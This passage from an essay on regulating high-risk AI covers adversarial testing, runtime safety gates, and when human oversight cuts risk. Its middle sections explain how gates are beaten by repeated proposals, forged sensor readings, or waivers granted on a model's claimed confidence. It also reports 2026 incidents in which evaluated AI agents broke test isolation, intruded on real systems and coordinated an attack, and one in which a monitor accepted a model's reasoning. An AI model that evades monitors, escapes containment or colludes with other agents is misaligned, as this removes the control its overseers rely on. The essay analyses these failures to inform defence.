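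The budget should therefore be based on the threat model rather than the provider's convenience. Nasr and colleagues do not treat a defence as computationally secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could defeat it in 24 hours, which suggests a useful lower limit. A regulator could reject any security claim based on testing with less effort than that, at least where the attacker can work on a copy of the system.

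### What a rule should require of adversarial tests

Unlike Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a rule should require a written threat model before testing begins and let each sector's authority set the weakest attacker a provider may assume. The provider should have to justify any assumption that attackers don't know the system's design.

Testers should adapt their attacks to the defence and include both people and programs. Some should be attackers the developer did not train against. Fixed lists of old attacks are useful for checking that an update has not reintroduced a known vulnerability, but they should not count as evidence that the system resists new attacks. After each repair, the provider should bring in new attackers, because the earlier ones may only confirm that their own attacks have stopped working.

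The report should give success rates at several budgets and for each task separately. It should also state the attackers' access, working hours and computing power, the model version, and whether the attackers could learn from earlier attempts. If an AI model judged the results, people should check a sample of its verdicts, since attacks can fool the judge too. The provider also has to show that the system still does its job, because a model that refuses every request would pass any test of harmful output.

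For poisoning, the rule should require records of where the data came from and who could change them, and an audit of the final mixture. For language models, it should require results from matched tests with and without signs that the model is being tested.

If attackers succeed within the budget, or their success rate is still climbing when it runs out, the provider should assume that someone will get through and must then show what limits the damage. At the waterworks, this means showing that an attacker who fully controls the model's proposals still can't get a hazardous dose past the gate.

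## What can runtime control guarantee?

A well-built gate can keep a system within its limits whatever the model proposes, even if an attacker chooses the proposals. Engineers can then retrain or replace the model without repeating the safety argument. The guarantee depends on the gate's information about the plant, on the fallback, and on there being no route around the gate.

### The Simplex architecture

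Most runtime control follows a 1990s design called Simplex, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the design with a car driving towards a wall. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres a second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres a second every second.

Suppose a car is heading towards a wall at 20 metres per second. An AI driver, the high-performance controller, proposes an action ten times a second. The fallback is full braking, which slows the car at 5 metres per second squared and stops it in 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. The safe operating envelope is every combination of distance and speed from which full braking still stops the car in time. At this speed, a car 30 metres from the wall is outside the envelope even before it hits anything, because full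 braking can no longer prevent the collision.

The monitor predicts where each proposed action would leave the car a tenth of a second later. If that state is inside the envelope, the switch lets the action through; otherwise, it applies the brakes. At 45 metres from the wall, holding the speed would bring the car to 43 metres, so the switch lets the action through. At 41 metres, holding the speed would bring the car to 39 metres, which is too close, so the switch brakes at once and the car stops a metre short of the wall.

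The car starts inside the envelope, every accepted action leaves it inside, and braking keeps it inside, so it never hits the wall. This argument does not depend on how the AI driver works.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions, which *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states formally. First, any action the monitor approves must be safe. Second, the system must start in a state from which the fallback works, and the fallback must keep it in such states. Third, conditions must stay within the range for which engineers established the first two assumptions. On ice that halves the braking force, the car needs 80 metres to stop instead of 40, and a monitor still set for 40 would let it crash. Engineers can allow for moderate errors by shrinking the envelope or by assuming the worst braking they consider possible.

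For complicated systems, engineers often can't calculate the envelope in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from each proposed state and accept the proposal only if the simulated recovery ends somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these predictions can become less accurate as the recovery gets longer.

A waterworks can't stop supplying water, so its fallback might be to close the river intake and supply the town from a tank of treated water. If operators may need six hours to restore treatment by hand, the envelope has to include the tank level. The monitor must switch to the fallback before the tank falls below six hours' supply, even if every dose so far has been correct.

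The monitor and the fallback also need protection from the software they guard against. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs a neural controller and the safety functions on one chip but in two isolated virtual machines. The virtual machine with the safety functions also handles the sensors and motors, so an intruder who took over the neural controller's side would still have to get past the monitor. Experiments with a pendulum and a small rover confirmed that the fallback could prevent faults caused by the neural controller, but they did not test the isolation against attackers.

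### Twelve saves in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same design to a human pilot. It continuously predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

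Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system in *Auto GCAS* with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, and reports that more than 600 aircraft carry it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it dates from a different time. These saves are convincing evidence that the system works, but they do not give a success rate, because they leave out any crashes it failed to prevent. Even if it had succeeded in 12 out of 12 emergencies, its failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence.

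The designers of a ground collision avoidance system for aircraft ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. They put preventing collisions last because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an activation would not count as a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to avoid a crash, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. They gave up some safety margin to make the system acceptable to pilots.

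Neither Lockheed Martin's account nor the laboratory's gives the number of nuisance activations in service. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) reports that pilots generally accepted the system in its first year and trusted it appropriately, which is some indirect evidence that nuisance activations are tolerable.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. The system's record shows that simple software can guard an unpredictable controller when the danger is easy to define, such as hitting the ground. That record is much weaker evidence for tasks in which engineers struggle to define the danger.

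### Ten chances to get past the gate

The argument about the car assumes that the monitor never approves a dangerous action. Many gates instead rely on a statistical check with a known error rate. The waterworks gate, for example, wrongly admits 5% of hazardous proposals. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that such a rate becomes misleading if the AI can try again.

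Suppose the model submits ten hazardous doses in turn and the pump delivers the first one that the gate admits. If the gate's errors are independent, it rejects all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so it admits one with probability 40%. With 50 proposals, the probability of admitting one rises to 92%. Repeated proposals don't require an attacker, because AI planners commonly generate several candidates or retry after a rejection. The waterworks model now proposes a hazardous dose ten times a day, and the gate admits about one every two days. If the model made ten attempts each time instead of one, the gate would admit about four hazardous doses a day.

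As with repeated attacks, the risk is lower if the errors tend to coincide. But if they never coincide, the probabilities add up to 50% over ten attempts, so a provider that knows only the 5% rate can't promise a lower risk.

The remedy is to certify the whole set of allowed actions at once. The gate first calculates a set in which every action should be safe, meaning that it stays within the limits and leaves the fallback usable. It then admits only proposals in that set. The model cannot get an unsafe action through by retrying if the set contains none, but an attacker could find and use even a single one. Wan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over all possible AI models, the probability of carrying out an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the set contains an unsafe action.

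Suppose the gate's instruments show that the river's cloudiness is between 10 and 14 units. If doses of 2 to 3.5 milligrams per litre are safe at 10 units, 3 to 4.5 are safe at 14, and the safe range rises steadily in between, then any dose from 3 to 3.5 is safe throughout, and the gate can let the model choose within that range. If the cloudiness could be anywhere from 10 to 20 units, and the safe range at 20 is 4 to 5, no single dose is safe at every possible level and the fallback has to take over. Better instruments would reduce the uncertainty and so give the model a wider range of doses to choose from.

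Wan and colleagues then bound the probability that the system breaks its safety limits at any time during T steps:

P(violation) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η

Each ᾱ is the risk that the allowed set contains an unsafe action at that step. The last term, η, is the residual risk that the fallback, or the design argument behind it, fails. Even a one-in-a-million risk per proposal adds up to 36.5% over a year at 1,000 proposals a day.

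Engineers can avoid this accumulation if the gate calculates its set by a fixed rule, without statistically testing individual actions. The remaining statistical risk is that the true state of the plant falls outside the range estimated from the instruments. If engineers can bound that risk at Γ for the whole period, the total risk is at most Γ + η, however many proposals the model makes. Bounding it over long periods requires statistical methods designed for continuous monitoring. The range must also hold for all readings together. If 13 independent readings each have a 95% range, all 13 ranges contain the true values only 51% of the time.

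The most important condition is that nothing bypasses the gate. If the model can write directly to the pump even 1% of the time, the bound does not cover its actions at those times. The gate also must not waive a check because the model reports high confidence, since an attacker would make the model report high confidence every time. The model's suggestions can safely narrow the set of allowed actions but not widen it. These guarantees are theorems rather than measurements, so each risk in the sum still needs evidence from the actual plant.

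Some designs deliberately let the AI try again after its proposed action is rejected. An earlier version of Bansal and colleagues' system for driverless cars could override the AI only by stopping the car, which made the system overcautious. In the new version, the safety layer reports which limit the proposal broke and lets the AI try once more before the fallback takes over. This is safe under their assumption that the check never approves an unsafe action, but if the check had a 5% error rate, the second attempt would add risk.

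### When safe and dangerous states look alike

A gate's information limits how well it can block unsafe actions without refusing safe ones. Wan and colleagues express this limit as ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1 for two states of the plant, one in which a particular action is safe and one in which it is dangerous. In the dangerous state, ᾱ is the risk that the allowed set contains an unsafe action. In the safe state, β is the probability that the gate refuses the action. The term δ measures how well the gate's information separates the two states, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the information always distinguishes them.

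If safe and dangerous states look identical to the gate, it has to treat them identically. A gate that admits the action 99% of the time when it is safe will also admit it 99% of the time when it is dangerous, so it cannot be both reliable and useful. Partial information helps only in proportion to how well it distinguishes the two states. If δ is 0.3 and the gate may admit the dangerous action at most 1% of the time, it must refuse the safe action at least 69% of the time.

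No algorithm can overcome this limit, though a better sensor can raise δ. Engineers can also choose an action that is safe in both states, or show in advance that the dangerous state can't occur. If neither is possible, the gate should hand control to the fallback.

Wan and colleagues let an attacker control the AI completely, but they do not analyse forged sensor data, so the consequences described here are inferred from their inequality. An attacker who can write every reading the gate uses can make a dangerous state look exactly like a safe one, which reduces δ to 0 however accurate the instruments are. The bound of Γ + η also no longer holds, because engineers calculated Γ for ordinary measurement errors. An operator who sees the same readings may be fooled too.

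If the attacker can reach only some of the sensors, the others still limit the damage, provided the gate uses them. Engineers should therefore calculate δ using only the sensors that, under the threat model, the attacker cannot reach. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that incoming data are within a reasonable range. This catches many broken sensors, but a competent attacker will forge values within that range. The same reasoning applies to Auto GCAS, which relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

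### Agents that use software tools

A few numbers can define the envelope for a car, but an envelope is much harder to write for an AI agent that sends emails, edits files and makes payments. A gate can enforce a list of permitted recipients exactly, but nobody has a formula for whether an email misleads a customer. A rule against misleading emails will often have to be checked by another AI model with a statistical error rate, so retries become a problem again. Harm can also build up from actions that are acceptable individually. A limit of €100 per payment does not prevent 1,000 payments of €100, so the envelope has to cover totals as well.

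The fallback is also harder to design for an agent than for a car. A car that brakes ends up stationary, but stopping an agent does not recall the emails it has sent. Stopping it halfway through a task can cause harm, for example if it has deleted the old copy of some records but not yet saved the new one.

A gate could still use the idea of a recoverable state by admitting an action only if someone could undo it afterwards. Deleting a file would pass if a tested backup exists. An email to a stranger can't be undone, so the gate could hold it for a person to approve. These checks would slow agents down considerably, so operators would probably want to reserve them for actions that can do serious harm.

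### When isolation failed in 2026

Isolation from outside systems satisfies the no-bypass condition for an agent in a test environment. In 2026, that isolation failed during cybersecurity tests at two leading AI companies.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor its testing partner knew about the open connection, and the two affected organisations Anthropic had been in touch with by the time it was published had not noticed the intrusions. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic's first review missed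 it and the company found it only in August.

In one incident, a model published harmful software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Stopping the model after publication would not have removed the software from those systems.

The second company was OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, investigated the attack and found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist took part in the investigation.

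These failures call for different checks. Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open, and the company believes its incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. Checking the connection before each test could have caught the problem. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, which checking the settings would probably have missed. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

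When agents can communicate, a gate that checks each one separately may approve several actions that look harmless but together amount to an attack. Wan and colleagues' bound covers a single gate, and they note that the risk would have to be recalculated for several gates on separate channels.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added monitors that can block an action before it runs. In later tests, these monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Because Anthropic built them after those incidents, the tests are weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds of incident. Another monitor, which reviewed transcripts afterwards, missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment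 was simulated. A gate that waives its checks when the model reports high confidence has the same weakness.

### Testing the gate, the fallback and the routes around them

For machines, regulators can start from ASTM F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. In any field, a rule should require the provider to state the envelope, the conditions in which it holds, and every input the gate relies on, including any from the model.

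If the gate uses a fixed rule, the provider should prove that the gate enforces the stated limits. If it uses a statistical check, the provider should report the risk over a whole period of use, assuming as many retries as the system allows, instead of the error rate for one proposal. Switching to the fallback after the first rejection is a simple way to remove the risk from retries. The provider should also report how often the gate refuses safe actions, because people switch off gates that interrupt them too often. Testers should feed the gate forged readings and report which sensors they had to control before a hazardous action got through.

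The provider should test the fallback from the edge of the envelope, in the worst conditions that the operating domain allows. At the waterworks, this means a storm with only six hours of water in the tank. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the fallback fails at most about 1% of the time. Few waterworks could run that many real drills, so most trials would have to use a validated simulator. The provider should also state how long the fallback can run safely and who takes over afterwards.

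To show that nothing bypasses the gate, the provider should list every route from the model to the equipment or the outside world, including maintenance connections, shared storage and other agents. Testers should then try to use those routes and look for others. At the waterworks, they could disconnect the gate during a drill and send commands from the model's computer. If the pump still responds, the commands have bypassed the gate. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment.

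Such tests can't prove that no route exists, and a change of settings can open a new one. The provider should therefore repeat the checks after every change and keep network logs where the model can't alter them. People may need an off switch, as F-16 pilots do, but the model must not be able to operate it, and the logs should record each use. If a provider can't show that an agent's isolation holds, the agent should not have access to tools that can do serious, irreversible harm.

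## When does human oversight reduce risk?

A gate can enforce only written limits, and most fallbacks eventually hand control to a person. Regulators therefore want people to oversee high-risk AI, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what those people should be able to do. Whether this oversight reduces risk depends on how many dangerous outputs people catch in time and how much harm their needless interventions cause, both of which a provider can measure.

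### Four conditions and their tests

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and identifies four conditions an overseer needs to meet to do so.

The overseer needs causal power, the ability to change the outcome. A broken stop button gives none, and neither does a veto that managers ignore by default. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a danger and choose an action that reduces it. A third condition is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion or alcohol can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The fourth is fitting intentions. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could meet the other three conditions and still do harm by overruling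 the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different oversight. An inspector needs something more definite, and could ask a waterworks to run tests like these:

| Condition | Test at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Causal power | The operator rejects a dose during a drill. Does the pump obey, and how soon? |
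| Epistemic access | Operators judge recorded cases with known answers, using only their normal screen. How many hazardous doses do they recognise, and do they choose a safe response? |
| Self-control | Operators repeat the exercise at the end of a night shift. How much worse do they do? |
| Fitting intentions | Do the logs show approvals too quick for anyone to have read the screen? Does stopping the pump cost the operator money? |

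The last row is the weakest, since people tend to behave well when they know someone is checking. Incentives are easier to inspect than motives. For example, an operator whose bonus depends on the volume of water supplied has a reason to keep the pump running. Sterz and colleagues point out that even accountability can backfire, because overseers who must file a report after every override may let a bad output through to avoid explaining themselves.

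An operator could pass all these tests without making the water safer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. Applying that standard to the waterworks requires some arithmetic.

### Fifty-five flags a day

Suppose first that the operator reviews all 1,000 daily proposals, with no gate filtering them beforehand. Ten are hazardous, and the operator catches six. The operator also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 harmless ones, or about 50. Only 11% of the roughly 55 daily flags are therefore correct, because harmless proposals are so much more common than hazardous ones.

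Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell danger from safety from how readily they raise the alarm. Imagine that each proposal gives the operator an impression of danger. Impressions of harmless proposals follow a bell curve, impressions of hazardous ones follow the same curve shifted upwards, and the operator flags everything above some threshold. The size of the shift, called d′, measures the ability to tell them apart:

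d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.60) − Φ⁻¹(0.05) ≈ 0.25 + 1.64 ≈ 1.9

Here Φ⁻¹ again turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Telling the operator to be more careful only lowers the threshold. With d′ fixed at 1.9, these are some of the available results:

| Hazardous proposals caught | Harmless proposals flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 of 10 | 10 a day | 25% |
| 6 of 10 | 50 a day | 11% |
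| 9 of 10 | 266 a day | 3% |

To catch more hazards without more false flags, the waterworks has to raise d′, perhaps with better instruments or more time for each decision.

False flags also carry a risk, because someone has to replace each rejected dose. Let q be the probability that a replacement is hazardous. Each day the operator removes 6 hazardous doses and introduces 55.5 × q new ones, so oversight reduces risk only if q is below 6/55.5, or 11%. This threshold equals the share of flags that are correct, as it always does if all hazardous doses are equally harmful. A competent operator should easily get more than 89% of replacement doses right.

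With the gate back in place, only about one hazardous proposal every two days reaches the operator. The operator catches 0.3 a day but still flags about 50 harmless ones each day, so only 0.6% of the flags are right. If more than about one in 166 replacement doses is hazardous, the operator makes the water more dangerous. A good gate therefore raises the standard that manual dosing has to meet, and a provider can't assume that adding a person to an already safe system makes it safer.

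### Twelve seconds to decide

If all 1,000 proposals arrive in one eight-hour shift, the operator has about 29 seconds for each. At five minutes a flag, investigating 55 flags takes 4.6 hours, which leaves about 12 seconds for each proposal.

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or the kinds of answer that the AI handled badly. The workshops were small and recorded people's experience rather than their error rates, but frustration is a problem if the job depends on motivation.

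Rare errors make it harder to stay alert. An operator who approves every proposal without looking is right 99% of the time, or 99.95% of the time behind the gate. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to turn to other work when a system is reliable. If nothing bad happens for a while, this can grow into what psychologists call learned carelessness. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the model or the gate can therefore make the operator worse at catching errors, so the 60% catch rate in the example may fall.

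### Cadets, annotators and radiologists

Automation bias can lead a person to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Gaube and colleagues cite Green and Chen (2019) among the evidence that overseers can add inaccuracies and biases of their own.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, and the public in 9.0%.

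These figures understate how often bad advice misled people. Their denominators, 516 and 1,592 trials, appear to include every easier trial with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of those. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Two pathology experiments, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also divide by all AI-assisted judgements, which measures how common the error is overall. To measure how often its model's wrong suggestions mislead people, a provider should divide by the number of wrong suggestions.

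The cadets did about twice as well on either measure, but the reason is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. In the practice rounds, the public identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, against 77% for the cadets, and people who are guessing have little reason not to switch. The adjustment includes practice scores, but the public also took the test three years earlier than the cadets, before AI tools were so widespread. The design also could not detect errors of omission.

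People can also be too reluctant to accept advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system. By the published count, both groups in the West Point study kept their own answer despite correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that count probably includes people who already agreed with the advice.

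The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence that people correct AI errors less often when doing so takes effort. In the experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), participants checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one let more errors through, as the safety report says, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). A waterworks should still worry about the missed errors, because approving a hazardous dose is usually much worse than questioning a harmless one.

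The type of error made a far larger difference. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistaken digits, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only if they understood the accounting rules. An operator might notice a misplaced decimal point but miss a normal-looking dose that is wrong for today's water, so a single catch rate for all errors could hide the more dangerous weakness. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, although only 1,230 participants answered the survey about their attitudes.

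Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Sánchez warns against applying these numbers to hospitals, since real systems err far less often and no patient's treatment depended on the answers in the experiment.

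In another study from the same review, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service found 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but 39% when using an AI system that missed those cancers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding an AI system's output when its prediction was uncertain helped on balance but increased false negatives. An operator who has learned to wait for warnings may look less closely at a dose that comes without one.

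Evidence that training stops overseers from being misled by AI errors is thin. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them suggestions with planted errors. The study had no comparison group of untrained physicians, so the course may have helped somewhat. Overseers may also lose the skills they need to take over from an AI system. At four Polish centres, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the centres adopted an AI detector to 22.4% afterwards. Other changes during the six months studied could explain some of the drop.

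### Why breast screening went well

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, noticed that among about a dozen studies of automation bias, most of those that found the bias had used paid online workers or given experts a task from outside their job. Studies in which experts did their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with no stake in a task do the minimum.

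These studies are a good reason not to predict a chemist's behaviour from that of online workers. But there are only a few of them, and the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were experts doing a familiar task. Perhaps knowing that a mistake would matter protects people more than expertise does.

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI system gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

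*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports encouraging final results from the trial. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard screening, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were also slightly rarer, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. Lund University presents this as 12% fewer, but the statistical uncertainty runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows only that AI support was not much worse on this measure, and it did not measure deaths.

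The trial is strong evidence that the arrangement works as a whole, but it provides little evidence of how well radiologists catch the AI system's mistakes, because no group had the AI system read the scans alone. The arrangement may have worked largely because a radiologist can check a marked spot quickly by looking at it. Checking a full diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. That might explain why, in a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Sánchez offers this explanation as a hypothesis, which the trials did not test.

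If it is right, the waterworks should focus on making doses easy to check. For example, the screen could show the latest laboratory sample beside the sensor reading, along with the dose that a simple formula would give. Operators could also choose a dose before seeing the model's, which seems to reduce its influence on their judgement. They would have time to do that for a few proposals a day, but not for 1,000.

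### An alibi for bad systems?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies on how public bodies should oversee algorithms and concluded that they rest on an untested assumption that people can do what the policies ask of them. Most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people cannot do this reliably. The policies then make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty or unfair algorithm and defend it by saying that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision.

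Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is more mixed. Operators have caught errors by automated systems, and research has identified designs that help them do so. In one design, the machine narrows the options to a set that very probably contains the right answer, and a person chooses if more than one remains. This made decisions more accurate on some tasks. Gaube and colleagues accept that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but think the solution is to spread the work across an organisation. For example, one person might check individual outputs, developers might look for drift over weeks, and a compliance officer might have the power to order retraining.

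These replies show that oversight can work, which is compatible with Green's proposal. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit that justification to public review before adopting the algorithm. The disagreement is over systems that lack this evidence, which current rules mostly allow and Green would stop. For high-risk systems, Green has the better argument, since an agency that relies on an untested overseer has no more assurance than one that relies on an untested gate.

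Evidence that oversight works will be harder to get in some fields than others. A laboratory can establish whether a dose was hazardous, but many of Green's examples concern courts and welfare offices, where people disagree about what the right decision would have been. An agency there may be unable to show that its staff catch errors. That seems a reason to be more careful about using the algorithm, and it doesn't justify a lower standard of proof.

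The four conditions also help assign blame. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An operator with 12 seconds per proposal and a misleading screen lacks at least one of these, so most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the job. People in that position seem to feel the same way. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to the resulting crash, than those who had one. Operators may still be legally liable, so they need records of their workload and of what the screen showed them.

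### Attacking the person instead of the model

Attackers can also target overseers. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, maps the information that reaches an overseer: data from the AI system, advice from support software, reports from users, instructions from managers and guidelines from outside advisers. Anyone who can forge one of these may be able to steer the overseer's decisions without tampering with the model.

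An attacker can undermine any of the four conditions. False readings or doctored explanations misinform the operator, and a compromised interface might show the pump as stopped while it is still running. Threats can take away an operator's self-control, and bribes can change their intentions. An attacker could also get a job as an overseer.

An attacker can overload the operator without first obtaining a false approval. If someone makes a sensor flicker so that the number of suspicious proposals doubles, the operator has about 110 flags to investigate. At five minutes each, these would take more than nine hours, which is longer than an eight-hour shift. The attacker can then wait for the operator to start approving proposals without reading them.

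Ditz and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures such as encrypted connections, intrusion detection, staff training and simulated attacks, including attacks on the oversight process itself. At the waterworks, a tester could forge a reading or telephone the control room pretending to be a manager. Operators need a way to check the water without relying on the network that carries the readings, even if it is only a hand-held meter and a sampling tap. A second operator at another screen makes bribery and threats harder, but doesn't protect against a false reading that appears on both screens.

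### What to demand before counting on an operator

A provider that counts human oversight as a safeguard should have to measure how often it works. The most practical way is to plant hazardous proposals in the operator's normal work, while the software keeps them from the pump whatever the operator decides. If operators catch all 29 of 29 planted errors, the waterworks can state with 95% confidence that they catch at least about 90% of errors of that kind. Measuring a catch rate near 60% to within ten percentage points takes about 92 planted errors, or 46 shifts at two per shift. With the gate in place, it would take about six months for that many real hazardous proposals to reach operators, and the waterworks might never learn about the ones that everyone missed.

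Planting errors probably makes operators more alert than usual, because two planted errors a day, on top of one real error every two days, make errors five times as common. The provider should therefore report how often it planted errors and test whether the catch rate falls when it plants fewer. The planted errors should include doses that are too low, doses that look normal but are wrong for the conditions, and cases in which a warning system stays silent. The provider should report results separately for each type of error and for the start and end of a shift. It also needs to report false flags and the share of replacement doses that were hazardous, so that readers can tell whether the operator reduces the risk or adds to it.

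Workload limits should come from the same trials. If operators caught 80% of planted errors at 30 proposals an hour and 50% at 125, a waterworks that runs at 125 can't claim the 80% rate. It can hire more operators or show them fewer proposals. An operator who sees only the 100 most doubtful of the 1,000 proposals in an eight-hour shift has nearly five minutes for each. The other 900 then need a different safeguard, and someone should review a random sample of them in case the selection is wrong.

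The override has to work in practice. Operators should use it in regular drills that record how long the equipment takes to respond. Managers should not penalise overrides made in good faith. If they ask operators to explain overrides in writing, they should also ask them to explain a sample of approvals.

Some harms happen too fast for an operator to prevent. If a hazardous dose reaches the water mains in four minutes and a careful check takes five, the provider should not be allowed to count the operator as a safeguard against it, however skilled the operator is. The time available should be compared with slow responses, such as the slowest 5% in night drills, because about half of responses take longer than the typical one. For harms this fast, the rule should require an automatic safeguard that works without the operator, or forbid the use. The operator may still help over longer periods,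 for example by noticing in a month of logs that the model adds too little after every storm.

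## What must continue after a system is approved?

Approval rests on evidence about one version of a system under the conditions of its trials. A new housing estate upstream can change what washes into the river, taking the water outside the system's operating domain even if the software stays the same. The supplier may retrain the model, which makes most of the old test results out of date. An attacker who already has access may also wait until the assessors have left before acting.

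A careful waterworks operator can detect drift and track updates. A patient attacker is a harder problem, because even sound evidence gathered before approval can contain no information about the attack.

### Attackers who wait

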